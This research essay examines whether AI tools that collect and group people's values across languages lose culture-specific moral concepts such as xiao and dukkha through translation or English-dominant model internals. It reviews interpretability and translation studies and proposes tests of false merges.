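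In a separate survey, readers in all 14 languages gave more than 2,100 preferences between pairs of morals. When people had written both morals, readers slightly preferred the one from their own culture. When GPT-4o had written one of them, readers preferred it in every condition, including over morals by people from their own culture. Models may write more fluently than people paid to complete an online task. Whatever the reason, readers can prefer a statement that is less specific to their culture.

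The clearest implication for tools that collect values is that a model drafting a card from an interview may move it towards a common value, and the participant may like the result. This is another reason to be cautious about the finding that 95% of participants in the American trial felt their merged card represented them. A model that names a group of cards could do the same, because "Respect for parents" is a more common phrase than anything that mentions mourning. Asking the model to answer as a native speaker doesn't seem to prevent this, since Wu and Piper's models already had that instruction.

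People can also mislabel a group. Li and colleagues noticed that their moral category "authority" mixed family disputes with institutional ones, so they split it and identified the family half with xiao. A model then sorted the dilemmas, using instructions that defined family authority as covering parents and children, siblings, in-laws and household rules. A quarrel over how long a visiting sister may use the bathroom would therefore count under xiao, although it has nothing to do with what children owe their parents. The label would be misleading even if the model followed its instructions perfectly.

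The story-morals study didn't test whether models can tell two morals apart. A model that writes bland morals might still recognise that two specific ones differ. The participants were also interpreting novels, not describing their own values. Both models are well behind current ones, which may write more varied morals and follow strict criteria more closely.

### A test of merging itself

No known study measures how often encoders or model judges wrongly merge culture-specific values. Such a test would take fairly little work, mainly choosing the pairs of values to compare.

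Bilingual members of each tradition should choose the pairs, because they know best where a translation misleads. For each culture-specific concept, they would name the nearest English value and describe a situation in which the two lead to different advice, as with the musician whose mother died fourteen months ago. A second group of bilingual members would respond to the same situations without seeing the first group's answers. If the second group didn't agree that the advice differs, the pair wouldn't count as distinct. The organisers should publish these disputed pairs too, since they may reflect disagreement within the tradition.

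The test would need three kinds of pairs:

- **Culture-specific pairs**, such as xiao and respect for parents, which a tool should keep apart.
- **English pairs that also differ**, such as fairness as equal shares and fairness as keeping to the rules. These show whether a system has special trouble with other traditions or with fine distinctions in general.
- **Paraphrases of one concept**, both within a language and across two languages, which a tool should merge. Some should share few words, so that a system can't succeed by matching vocabulary.

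All entries should be about as long and detailed as real values cards. Each pair should appear once with the concept's name and once without it. Many language models were probably trained on text explaining that xiao means more than respect for parents, so the name alone might prompt the right answer. Without the name, the judge has to work from the description, as the search step in moral graph elicitation does. Lesser-known concepts would help for the same reason.

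Several encoders, including LaBSE and newer ones, should score every pair, with results reported at a range of thresholds. Several current models should then judge the pairs using Klingefjord and colleagues' four criteria. Each model should be given every pair in both orders, and more than once, to show whether its answers are stable.

The results should include both error rates:

$$\text{false merge rate}=\frac{\text{distinct pairs merged}}{\text{all distinct pairs}}\qquad \text{missed merge rate}=\frac{\text{paraphrase pairs kept apart}}{\text{all paraphrase pairs}}$$

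Either rate alone would be misleading. For example, a system that never merges anything has no false merges. The invented results below show how the three kinds of pairs would help interpret a score.

| | Culture-specific pairs merged | Distinct English pairs merged | Paraphrases kept apart | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 35% | 10% | 15% | Loses culture-specific concepts in particular |
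| System B | 30% | 30% | 10% | Merges too readily everywhere |
| System C | 5% | 5% | 60% | Avoids false merges mainly by rarely merging |

About 100 pairs of each kind would give usable estimates. If a system merged 20 of 100 culture-specific pairs, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points. With 25 pairs, it would be about 16 points, too wide to tell a good system from a poor one. Separate results for each tradition would need 100 pairs from each.

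Even a low false merge rate could matter, because a tool compares each new card with several candidates. Suppose a judge wrongly merges 5% of distinct pairs, and an embedding search gives it the five closest canonical cards for a new value that matches none of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that the new card is wrongly merged is about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23). The organisers could add a final stage that runs whole sets of cards through a tool and counts how many of the culture-specific ones remain.

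## Does moral meaning survive translation into English?

In a consultation held in several languages, the easiest way to compare a contribution in Chinese with one in Akan is to translate everything into English first. The software then needs only one similarity threshold. But it compares only the English versions, so it can't recover any distinction that the translator dropped.

Several recent studies have tested how much meaning language models keep when they translate. Broad moral categories survive very well, but there is less evidence on specific moral concepts, and it is less reassuring.

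### Broad moral categories survive translation into Polish

The most favourable evidence comes from *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (Skórski, 2026). Skórski used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to translate 51,744 English posts from Reddit and Twitter into Polish, for about 200 dollars. The posts covered everyday quarrels, politics, protest movements and a hurricane. Earlier research teams had labelled them by hand with the five original moral foundations, including purity, which Skórski calls "sanctity".

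One test compared each post with its translation using the encoder LaBSE. The average cosine similarity was 0.89, against about 0.30 for unrelated pairs.

In another test, Skórski trained classifiers to detect each moral foundation in the English posts and did the same with the Polish translations, to see whether software could still recognise the categories. The measure of success was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For "authority", this is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random post with that label than to a random post without it. Guessing would produce 0.5, and a perfect classifier would reach 1.

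| AUROC | Reddit, English | Reddit, Polish | Twitter, English | Twitter, Polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.801 | 0.785 | 0.837 | 0.818 |
| Care | 0.850 | 0.843 | 0.845 | 0.835 |
| Fairness | 0.776 | 0.771 | 0.843 | 0.830 |
| Loyalty | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.806 | 0.792 |
| Sanctity | 0.766 | 0.765 | 0.813 | 0.802 |

For authority on Reddit, the classifier ranked about 80 of every 100 such pairs correctly in English and 78 or 79 in Polish. Some topics had larger gaps, up to 0.047 for authority in tweets about the slogan "All Lives Matter". These classifiers used LaBSE embeddings, which might have favoured the translations, but a second model trained directly on the texts also showed gaps below 0.02. A good translation model is therefore unlikely to turn a complaint about cheating into a statement about loyalty.

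But all the posts were originally written in English, so they contained only moral ideas that someone had already expressed in English. A consultation that translates xiao starts with a Chinese idea that may be hard to express in English.

The categories are also very broad. The paper's examples of authority include a post telling people to respect their elders and follow traditional values. A translator could turn a post about offerings to dead parents into one about obeying living parents without changing its label, and the classifier would do just as well. Something similar may have happened with fairness. If Wierzbicka is right that no other language has an equivalent of "fair", the model must have replaced the word in many posts, yet the fairness classifiers lost only about 0.01.

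A classifier trained on the translations can also adapt to their errors. If the translation model always replaced one concept with another, the classifier would learn to treat the replacement as a sign of the category. Such consistent errors are quite likely when one model translates everything under the same instructions.

The similarity of 0.89 is limited evidence that moral meaning survived translation, because LaBSE is trained to score conventional translations as close, regardless of what they leave out. The translator also had instructions to leave hashtags, usernames and links unchanged, so parts of many tweets were identical in both versions. Claude Sonnet also reviewed about 200 translations per topic and found no problems in 94.6% of them. But it assessed tone, slang, formatting and proper names, not moral content, and a model from the same family had written the translations.

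Authority had the largest gap in both collections. Skórski attributes this to cultural differences in how Polish people express authority. That is doubtful because the Polish texts are a model's translations of English posts, so they don't show how Poles themselves talk about it. The paper suggests having trained Polish speakers relabel some of the posts, which would show whether they see authority in the same ones. The gap is small, but its cause is worth knowing because duties to parents usually fall under authority.

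Results for Polish may not hold for other languages. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) translated a dictionary of English moral words into five languages, then back into English as a check. The average similarity was 0.81 for Hindi, 0.78 for Russian, 0.76 for Spanish, 0.74 for Chinese and 0.68 for Arabic. These figures aren't comparable with Skórski's, since a single word gives a translator no context, but they vary considerably between languages.

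### Russian and Lingala texts after a round trip

*Metrics for Cultural Semantic Integrity in LLMs* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now rather old OpenAI model, to translate 483 Russian descriptions and stories and 483 Lingala texts into English and back. Lingala, a language of Central Africa, has far less written material than Russian for models to learn from. An embedding model then compared each original with its back-translation.

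The study reports two main scores. Semantic self-similarity is the cosine similarity between a text and its returned version. The neighbourhood preservation score concerns a text's relation to the others. For each original, the researchers listed the 20 most similar texts in the same language, *N*, and they made a second list, *N*′, for the returned version. The score is the number of texts on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

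$$\text{NPS}=\frac{|N\cap N'|}{|N\cup N'|}$$

If the lists have *m* texts in common, this equals *m*/(40 − *m*). Twelve shared neighbours, for example, give 12/28, or about 0.43.

| | Russian | Lingala |
|---|---|---|
| Average self-similarity | 0.922 | 0.329 |
| Average neighbourhood preservation | 0.453 | 0.075 |
| Neighbours kept by the median text | 12 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The Lingala texts seem to have lost nearly everything. Two random lists of 20 would share about one text (20 × 20 ÷ 482 ≈ 0.8), so sharing three is not much better than chance. The paper concludes that passing through English collapses the semantic structure of Lingala texts.

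However, the paper's own sample of "back-translated Lingala" is in Spanish. The original text is about returning to one's country and holding on to religious truth under communist rule, and the back-translation begins "Mi retorné al país". The authors discuss its more neutral moral tone but don't mention the change of language. If the model often answered in the wrong language, this could explain most of the low scores, because texts in different languages tend to have less similar embeddings even when their content matches. The paper doesn't report how many outputs were in Lingala. Its figures therefore can't show how well moral meaning survives translation from Lingala, though they show why a tool should automatically check the language of every translation.

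The Russian results have no such obvious fault. On average, the translated Russian texts were still very similar to their originals, as expected of competent translations, but the median text lost eight of its 20 closest neighbours.

### Why changed neighbours matter for grouping

A text's nearest neighbour can change even when its embedding moves only a little. A cosine similarity of 0.922 corresponds to an angle of about 23 degrees between the two embeddings. That shift is small if the question is whether the text is still recognisable, but the text's distances to two competing neighbours may differ by only a few degrees. The similarities in the following example are invented.

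| Similarity to a card about xiao | All cards in Chinese | All cards in English |
|---|---|---|
| Card about mourning rites | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Card about respect for elders | 0.78 | 0.84 |

None of these angles changes by more than about six degrees. But with a threshold of 0.80, the tool would group xiao with mourning rites before translation and with respect for elders afterwards. Each card might be an acceptable translation, so checking the cards one at a time wouldn't reveal that the groups had changed. Clustering depends on which entries are closest to one another, and self-similarity doesn't measure that.

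The lost neighbours can't yet be attributed to English, because the researchers didn't send the Russian texts through any other language or have a model reword them in Russian. Either might have changed the neighbours just as much. The same group of people wrote all the texts, in only two genres, so many texts may have had many almost equally close neighbours. *Distinguishing lexical deviation from semantic resilience in LLM-based round-trip translation* (2026) ran the reverse experiment, sending 200 English passages through Bulgarian, Russian and Chinese with four translation systems. Its author also advises against round trips when meaning matters, so translation in general may be the cause. A tool that groups translated entries could produce different groups whether the cause is English or translation in general.

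The Russian and Lingala study also measured moral shift. For Russian, it used a direction in the embedding space that runs from words for lies, betrayal and meanness to words for honesty, dignity and justice. The median Russian text moved only 0.003 along this direction, so translation didn't generally make the texts sound more or less virtuous. But a text about one virtue could become a text about another without moving along it, as with Osgood's dimension of good and bad.

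Round-trip translation also misses differences in meaning between terms that are standard translations of each other. A model would probably translate *bu daode* as "immoral", and then "immoral" back as *bu daode*. The returned text would match the original, even though the two terms bring different acts to mind. A misleading translation is therefore more likely to pass this test when it is firmly established.

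### Three English words for dukkha

Buddhist texts in Pali, the language of the Theravada scriptures, use the word *dukkha* for the condition that Buddhist practice aims to end. English translators have rendered it as "suffering", "stress" and "unsatisfactoriness". If a participant in a consultation named freedom from dukkha as a value, the translator's choice could determine which English entries it was merged with. This table gives illustrative advice for someone delighted about a recent promotion.

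| Rendering of dukkha | Likely neighbours in an English list | Advice that might follow |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering | Compassion, relief of pain | Nothing is wrong, so enjoy the job |
| Stress | Rest, work–life balance | Keep the workload under control |
| Unsatisfactoriness | Contentment, not clinging to things | Enjoy the job, but don't expect it to satisfy you for long |

In *PaliBench*, Metzger and Phophichit (2026) examined which kind of translation language models produce. They collected 1,700 passages that three Buddhist monks, Bhikkhu Bodhi, Bhikkhu Sujato and Bhikkhu Thanissaro, had each translated into English. They then had ten models translate the same passages and used an embedding model to find the human version closest to each result.

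Eight of the ten models produced translations closest to Bodhi's in 63% to 74% of passages. The two exceptions were Claude Opus 4.5, which was closest to Sujato's more modern English in 49% of passages, and Gemini 3 Pro, which was closest to Bodhi in 45% and to Sujato in 42%. Metzger and Phophichit regard Bodhi's style as the most academically conventional of the three, and they worry that people who read only machine translations will encounter one style where scholars have offered several.

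The preference for Bodhi may partly arise because Sujato's and Thanissaro's versions are both more similar to Bodhi's (0.88 and 0.89) than to each other (0.86). Any translation without a strong style of its own would therefore tend to be most similar to Bodhi's. The researchers recognise this but doubt that it explains the whole pattern. They didn't measure how the models translated dukkha, which they mention only as an example of a choice that affects how readers understand Buddhism.

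Their method might not have detected such choices anyway. Sujato calls the Buddha's followers "mendicants" instead of "monks" to avoid associations from other religions. The embedding model gave the two words nearly identical embeddings. This helps with grading translations because it doesn't penalise a legitimate alternative, but two translations can also score as almost equivalent despite a disagreement that matters to the translators.

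A conventional rendering does help with grouping. Suppose fifty Sri Lankan participants write about dukkha. If the model always translates it as "suffering", their entries will probably stay together, whereas three different renderings might scatter them across three groups. But their entries may also be grouped with those of English speakers who simply want less pain in the world. Keeping the word dukkha beside the English would keep the fifty entries linked and give a model judge evidence that they may mean something else. Metzger and Phophichit suggest that translation tools could show readers several valid renderings, which would also help whoever has to name the group.

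### Telling the translator about the context

A translator who knows the context can often choose better. Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, tested this by having GPT-4.5 translate five workplace e-mails, written by American English speakers, into Japanese under three sets of instructions. Fifty native Japanese speakers rated how appropriate the politeness, directness and formality were, from 1 to 7.

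| Instructions to the model | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Translate the e-mail | 5.52 |
| Translate it for a Japanese supervisor, in keeping with Japanese norms | 5.72 |
| The same, with an explanation of Japanese business etiquette | 5.83 |

Both longer prompts did reliably better than the first, but the difference between them was too small to be conclusive. With the simplest instructions, the model kept the supervisor's first name and added a polite suffix, but it switched to the surname when the prompt identified the reader.

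The study is about manners and translation out of English, so it doesn't show that context would preserve a moral concept. It does suggest that a consultation shouldn't send its translator isolated phrases. The tool could also send the question the participant was answering, the rest of the interview and any tradition the participant mentioned.

The translator's aim also matters. An e-mail should suit its reader, whereas a record of someone's values should be faithful to the writer. One of the e-mails asked for more time because a colleague's dashboard was out of date. With the etiquette instructions, the model added an admission of "my failure to check properly". The raters saw only the Japanese versions, so they couldn't have noticed the addition. A model told to make a Chinese participant's card sound natural to Americans might do the opposite and leave out the offerings. A consultation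 should instead tell the model to keep whatever an English-speaking reader would find unfamiliar.

Literal translation isn't always faithful either. In an example from Tenzer and colleagues, a Japanese employee is asked whether a report will be ready by five o'clock and replies that "it is possible". The employee may be signalling doubt, but in English the reply sounds close to agreement. If a participant gave a similar answer when asked whether a card represented them, a literal translation could make their doubt look like approval.

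### Do models understand more in the original language?

A tool could avoid some of these losses by letting a model judge read the original texts, though this depends on how well the model understands the language. *Is Translation All You Need?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared questions in their original languages with English translations and found that neither was always better.

On school mathematics problems in languages that are less common online, GPT-3.5 answered 27% correctly when it reasoned in the original language and 73% when it received an English translation. The content of an arithmetic problem is much the same in any language, so a model that is better at English gains much more from translation than it loses.

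The researchers then used real exam questions on language and social science, which often require local knowledge. Some clearly depend on the original wording, such as one about a Swahili proverb. Qwen1.5 and Yi, two models strong in Chinese, did better on the Chinese questions in Chinese than in English translation. But Llama 2, trained mainly on English, did better with English translations for every language tested. Liu and colleagues conclude that prompts in the native language tend to work better for culture-related tasks, provided the model is strong in that language.

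All these models are now old, but a newer study supports the same conclusion. *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,610 questions about everyday situations in 51 countries and regions, such as which flowers suit a particular festival. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to web search, answered 44.5% correctly in the original languages and 36.4% in English translation. Lin and colleagues suspect that translation loses some of the cultural context. Web search may also have contributed, since a question in Khmer is more likely to lead to Cambodian websites.

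These are questions of fact, and a model could know every festival custom in Cambodia without understanding what Cambodians think children owe their parents. Still, the original wording evidently gives models useful information that translation removes. A judge deciding whether two values match might benefit from it too, though the judge may do better with English when it knows the original language poorly. *No One Fits All* (2026) finds that the better choice depends partly on how much material a language has online, not only on translation quality. The safest course is to give the judge both versions and test its decisions separately in each language.

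### What a tool should keep when it translates

A tool that translates contributions before grouping them should store at least the following with each one:

- **The original text**, so that anyone who doubts a merge can return to it.
- **The participant's own word for the value**, which should also appear in the English version with a short explanation. Bilingual judges preferred this kind of annotation to a bare foreign word.
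- **More than one English rendering**, if competent translators would disagree, as they do about dukkha.
- **The translator's instructions and context**, including which model did the work, so that someone can repeat the translation later with a better one.

Storing the original texts takes few resources. The greater risk is that the tool will store them but not use them when it forms groups. When several people write in the same language, the tool should compare their original texts and use English only to find possible matches between languages.

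It could also group each language's entries twice, once from the originals and once from the translations. Suppose 200 Chinese cards form 60 groups in Chinese but only 45 in English. If the thresholds suit both languages equally well, translation has probably erased some distinctions. A Chinese speaker could then examine the pairs that merged only in English. The Russian results suggest that checking every changed neighbour would take too long, so the review should be limited to changes that affect a merge.

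This comparison can't detect a false merge between a Chinese card and an American one, because the American card has no Chinese original. Only the people who wrote the cards can judge whether the merge is false, and many of them won't read English. The tool should describe a few situations to them and ask what a chatbot guided by their value ought to advise. Someone in Shanghai who wants the chatbot to discourage loud music on trains can say so without knowing what the English word "immoral" leaves out. Translating the merged card back into Chinese isn't enough, because "immoral" would become *bu daode* and look correct.

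## Does English inside multilingual models change moral concepts?

A consultation could skip translation and give a model judge the original Swahili or Mandarin. English might still affect the result, because most large language models learn mainly from English text. Several studies suggest that such models process other languages in a space that English has shaped. If so, a judge comparing two Mandarin cards might lose the same distinctions a translator would lose, and nobody would have an English translation to check.

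### Reading a model's intermediate states as words

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers, the model's state. After the last layer, the model compares this state with every token in its vocabulary to decide which one should come next. The logit lens makes the same comparison earlier, at layer *ℓ*:

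$$p^{(\ell)}=\operatorname{softmax}\left(U h^{(\ell)}\right)$$

Here *h* is the state, *U* has one row of numbers for each token, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The lens shows which token the model would produce if it stopped at that layer.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the lens to Llama-2, whose training text was about 90% English. In one task, the model was given four French words with their Chinese translations, then *fleur* to translate. Although the task involved no English, the most likely token in the middle layers was "flower", and the Chinese word replaced it only near the end. In the largest, 80-layer version of Llama-2, no language stood out in the first 40 layers, English dominated the next 30, and Chinese dominated the last ten.

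Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's middle layers work with concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones. They don't conclude that the model translates everything into English. The middle-layer states scored only about 20% for alignment with the vocabulary, on a scale where a typical token would score 100%, so the lens misses most of what a state contains.

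### Which words pass through English

Language models are rarely asked for one-word answers. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four open models write sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and checked whether an English equivalent of each word appeared in the models' intermediate states.

| Model | Main training languages | Mandarin words that passed through English |
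|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 41% |

Only Aya has Mandarin among its main training languages, but that doesn't explain the other models' high rates. Mixtral and Llama had similar rates for Mandarin and for French and German, which are among their main training languages.

Nouns and verbs passed through English more often than words such as "the" and "and". When Llama wrote a French sentence about a boat, the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in its middle layers, but the grammatical words didn't pass through English. Values cards depend heavily on nouns and verbs, so their most important words are also the most likely to pass through English.

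The lens only reads a model's states. To find out whether those states affect the output, researchers can change them with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they add to the state while the model is writing:

$$h^{(\ell)}\leftarrow h^{(\ell)}+\gamma v,\qquad v=h^{(\ell)}(\text{love})-h^{(\ell)}(\text{hate})$$

This example pushes the text towards love, and *γ* sets the strength of the push. Schut and colleagues made steering vectors from sentences in each language and tested whether the vectors could make the model use a chosen word in its next sentence. Vectors made from English sentences worked best, even when the output was in another language. The researchers infer that these models choose their content words in a space centred on English.

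Another possible explanation is that the model represents English sentences more precisely because it was trained on far more English. More precise vectors would steer the model better even if all languages shared the same space equally. The vectors for one topic were also quite similar across languages, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8.

### Shared concepts that lie near English words

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model represents all its languages, and even computer code and images, in one shared space, where inputs with similar meanings lie close together. In the middle layers, the internal states for English sentences and their Chinese translations were more similar than those for unrelated sentences.

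The language that the lens finds in this space depends on the training data. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, English text passed near Chinese tokens, the reverse of Llama's pattern. BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mixture of languages, showed no clear intermediate language, though translations still had similar states. So a tool built on a Chinese model might pull ubuntu towards a Chinese concept instead of an English one.

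Closeness to English can be harmless when English has a word for the concept. For example, when Llama-3 completes a sum written in digits, its internal states pass near English number words such as "three". This doesn't change the sum, because "three" and 3 mean the same thing. The same argument doesn't apply to xiao, which has no exact English equivalent.

Wu and colleagues also used the words for "good" and "bad" to steer Spanish and Chinese text to be more positive or negative. The English words worked about as well as the Spanish or Chinese ones. This fits a shared space better than it fits the advantage for English that Schut and colleagues found, but the two studies used different tasks. "Good" and "bad" are also among the most general moral words, so this result is weak evidence about thick concepts.

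Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku has features (patterns of activity with an identifiable meaning) that don't depend on language. When the model gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, some of the same features were active each time, and others determined the language of the answer. This also supports a shared space, but the evidence again comes from words that translate easily.

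Training on a more balanced mix of languages seems to bring other languages into a model's layers without removing English. Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, applied the lens to a smaller version of Aya. When the model translated from English to Chinese, Japanese tokens also appeared in the later layers. English was still the most active language, though some English was expected because the input was English. Chinese dominated most layers during the same task in Chinese-LLaMA-2, a version of Llama-2 trained further on Chinese.

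Related languages could help preserve the concept of xiao. Japanese and Korean have words for filial piety that come from the same Confucian vocabulary, and a state near those words might keep more of the concept than one near "respect". None of these researchers tested this.

### Where a concept could be lost inside a model

The loss might also occur at the end of processing. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) studied word translation in 108 language pairs and found that models first compute the answer in a form that depends little on the target language, then convert it into that language. For most pairs, failures in this last step explained a dominant share of the errors. The step was especially unreliable for languages with little training text.

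A model that drafts a card in Swahili depends on the last step, so a vague Swahili card doesn't prove that the model failed to understand the participant. A judge that only answers "same" or "different" depends on that step much less, so a false merge is more likely to come from how it represents or compares the two values.

*Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) tested whether models do worse on cultural questions when their internal language keeps changing. It added long passages about Japan, the English-speaking world or the Chinese-speaking world to the prompt, and used questions with one-token answers, such as the name of a prime minister. A steadier internal language didn't reliably go with better answers. However, two of the three models got almost none of the Japanese and Chinese questions right, and in one of them the measure of steadiness barely changed, so the study is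 weak evidence that the internal language doesn't matter.

### Why the logit lens can't decide the question

The lens can only output tokens from the vocabulary. English has no single word for xiao, so the lens might show "respect" or a fragment of "filial" even if the model understands xiao perfectly. An invented example with three numbers per state shows why this output tells us so little.

| | First number | Second number | Third number |
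|---|---|---|---|
| State for xiao | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| State for respect for parents | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Token "respect" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Token "piety" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The lens multiplies and adds, giving both states a score of 3 for "respect" and 1 for "piety". Neither score depends on the third number, so the lens can't distinguish the states. But they differ, with a cosine similarity of about 0.85, and the third number might record the duties to dead parents, which later layers could still use. The lens would show the same words if the model had lost that information.

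The test words are a further limitation. Wendler and colleagues selected 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary and also have a single-token English translation. This made the results easy to interpret, but it excluded every concept that English can't express in one word. One of the words is a moral term, *de* (the second character of *daode*), which the sample prompt pairs with the French *vertu* (virtue). The test treats *de* as having an exact English counterpart, so it can't show whether any of the word's meaning was lost.

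Schut and colleagues used 72 words, including "bus", "water" and "thermodynamics". The closest to moral terms are "good" and "bad". Their list also pairs the English "brother" with the Chinese words for an older and a younger brother, who traditionally have different duties to each other. The scoring ignores such differences by design. A language model graded the English words found in the middle layers and counted close synonyms as matches. If a state for xiao passed near "devotion", this method might correctly show that the word went through English, but it couldn't show whether the part of its meaning that concerns mourning was lost.

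All these experiments need access to a model's internal numbers, so outside researchers can't repeat them on closed models. The models tested were also much older than those a consultation would use today. The behavioural studies below include newer models.

### What changes when a model reasons in another language

Researchers can also change the language and compare the answers, which requires no access to a model's internal states. In the study of moral dilemmas mentioned earlier, Li and colleagues separately varied the language of the dilemma and the language in which the model wrote out its reasoning. In all four combinations of English and Chinese, nine models judged whether each story's narrator had acted wrongly. The table shows how much the share of narrators judged to be in the wrong changed on average.

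| What changed | English-origin dilemmas | Chinese-origin dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the dilemma | 3.5 points | 3.3 points |
| Language of the reasoning | 7.2 points | 6.9 points |

The language of the reasoning mattered about twice as much, and models were generally more lenient when they reasoned in Chinese. But some models didn't follow the instruction about which language to reason in. Ernie, for example, never reasoned in English about the Chinese-origin dilemmas, even when told to. Among the six models that followed the instruction more than 90% of the time, the reasoning language mattered only about 1.5 times as much.

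The effect may not come entirely from language either. The instruction told the model it was a native speaker of the chosen language, which may have led it to role-play. The Chinese reasoning was also about a quarter as long as the English, and shorter reasoning tended to go with lenient verdicts.

For merging, the number of verdicts that change matters more than the average. On that measure, the two languages had roughly equal effects for the English-origin dilemmas. For the Chinese-origin ones, the language of the dilemma had a clearly larger effect in four of the nine models. The two measures can differ because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. In this invented example, each switch of language changes 15 verdicts out of 100.

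| What changed | From "not wrong" to "wrong" | From "wrong" to "not wrong" | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of the dilemma | 9 | 6 | 3 points |
| Language of the reasoning | 4 | 11 | 7 points |

A judge decides on each pair of values separately, so all 15 changes would matter in both rows. A consultation that controlled only the language of the reasoning would deal with half the problem.

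Li and colleagues also found that the models became more or less severe but ranked broad moral concerns, such as care and loyalty, in much the same order (a correlation of 0.88). Their reasons in a particular case could still differ greatly. One dilemma came from a woman who had told her parents about her brother's secret daughter. A model condemned her in English for violating her brother's privacy, but excused her in Chinese because she had acted out of concern for the truth and responsibility to her family. Both languages changed at once in this case, and the researchers picked it because the verdict changed, so it doesn't show how often such changes happen.

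### Different verdicts, similar reasons

*One Model, Many Morals* reports a similar contrast across six languages and 13 open models, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. In one test, the models judged dilemmas that speakers of each language had also judged. The models agreed most with English speakers, scoring 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement. They scored 0.62 in Chinese, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Asking in a participant's own language therefore does not guarantee that the model will judge as speakers of that language do.

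The explanations varied less than the verdicts. A second model sorted the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B, the best performer, into ten ethical frameworks. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences, was the most common in every language except Hindi, where deontology, which judges them by duties, came first. We would expect this if a model applied the same few moral ideas in every language. It doesn't show that English is the cause, since a shared space with no English bias could have the same effect.

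The labels may also make the reasoning look more uniform than it was. In the earlier example of the musician whose mother died fourteen months ago, one explanation might be that she should wait because performing would hurt her family, and another that she should perform because her audience would benefit. Both could count as utilitarian because they appeal to consequences, though they support opposite choices. The model that assigned the labels had learned mostly from English, and one expert checked 40 of its decisions, in English and Hindi only.

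In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) found much more variation. They wrote 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health, education and business, with no cultural details, and put them to five models in six languages. They then translated the answers into English and used a model to judge which culture each one reflected. It linked most answers to the culture of the language the question was asked in. So if the models did use English in their middle layers, that didn't make their answers the same across languages.

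However, their judge had to choose one of six cultures even if an answer reflected none of them. The name of a local school exam or currency might have been enough to decide the choice. This may be why the two studies seem to disagree. A model could mention the right festival or institution for each country but still weigh the choices the same way. In a consultation, such a model might write a Chinese card with convincing details about ancestral graves and then treat the graves as one way of showing respect for parents.

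### A judge told to reason in English

A designer might tell a judge to reason in English so that the organisers can read its explanations. The judge would still have the original cards, which is an advantage over translating them first. But if its notes describe xiao as "respect for parents" and it relies on those notes for the rest of its reasoning, the result would be the same as with a poor translation. This can happen regardless of how the model represents xiao internally.

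Nobody knows how often a change of language would alter a merging decision. In Li and colleagues' study, switching the language of the reasoning changed between 8% and 32% of verdicts, depending on the model and the set of dilemmas. If merging were equally sensitive, switching languages would change about 16 to 64 decisions in a consultation with 200 pairs. Comparing two short cards may be easier than judging a family quarrel, in which case the number would be lower.

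The simplest precaution is to run the judge twice, once reasoning in English and once in the language of the cards, and have people who know the tradition review the pairs on which the two runs disagree. Agreement between the runs doesn't prove that a merge is right, because if the model's concept of xiao is too close to respect for parents, it will make the same mistake in both languages.

### How to link English to a false merge

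The behavioural studies show that language affects a model's verdicts, but they can't show what happens inside the model. The internal studies found English there but didn't test merging. To connect the two, an experiment would have to change the English component of a model's states and check whether its merging decisions change too.

1. Choose an open model and give it pairs of values from the test of merging proposed earlier, in their original language. Record which pairs it merges wrongly.
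2. Check whether the two values in each pair can be told apart in the middle layers. A small classifier trained on the states could try to predict, for example, whether a card involves duties to the dead. Unlike the logit lens, it could use information that no token expresses.
3. Estimate the English component. Take the average state for a set of English sentences, *ē*, and the average for their Chinese translations, *c̄*, and subtract the difference while the model compares the cards:

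$$h^{(\ell)}\leftarrow h^{(\ell)}-\gamma(\bar e-\bar c)$$

4. Count the false merges again. Repeat the step with a random vector of the same length, and with a vector for a third language such as French.

As in the earlier test, the model should judge paraphrases, to show whether it has become less likely to merge in general. It should also answer some unrelated questions, in case the change has damaged its other abilities.

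| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Removing the English component reduces false merges, and the other vectors don't | English contributes to the error |
| Any vector reduces them equally | The model is reacting to the disturbance, not to English |
| The classifier can tell the values apart, but the judge merges them anyway | The model has the information and doesn't use it, so clearer instructions might help |
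| The classifier can't tell them apart in any layer | The model may never have learned the difference |

A second check would be to compare Llama-2 with Chinese-LLaMA-2, which share most of their training, although English dominates the first and Chinese the second. If the dominant language causes false merges, the Chinese version should make fewer of them with xiao. But it was also trained on more text about xiao, which could produce the same result. The researchers should therefore include pairs in Akan or Zulu, which neither model handles well. If the dominant language distorts unfamiliar concepts, each model's mistakes should lean towards concepts from its own dominant language.
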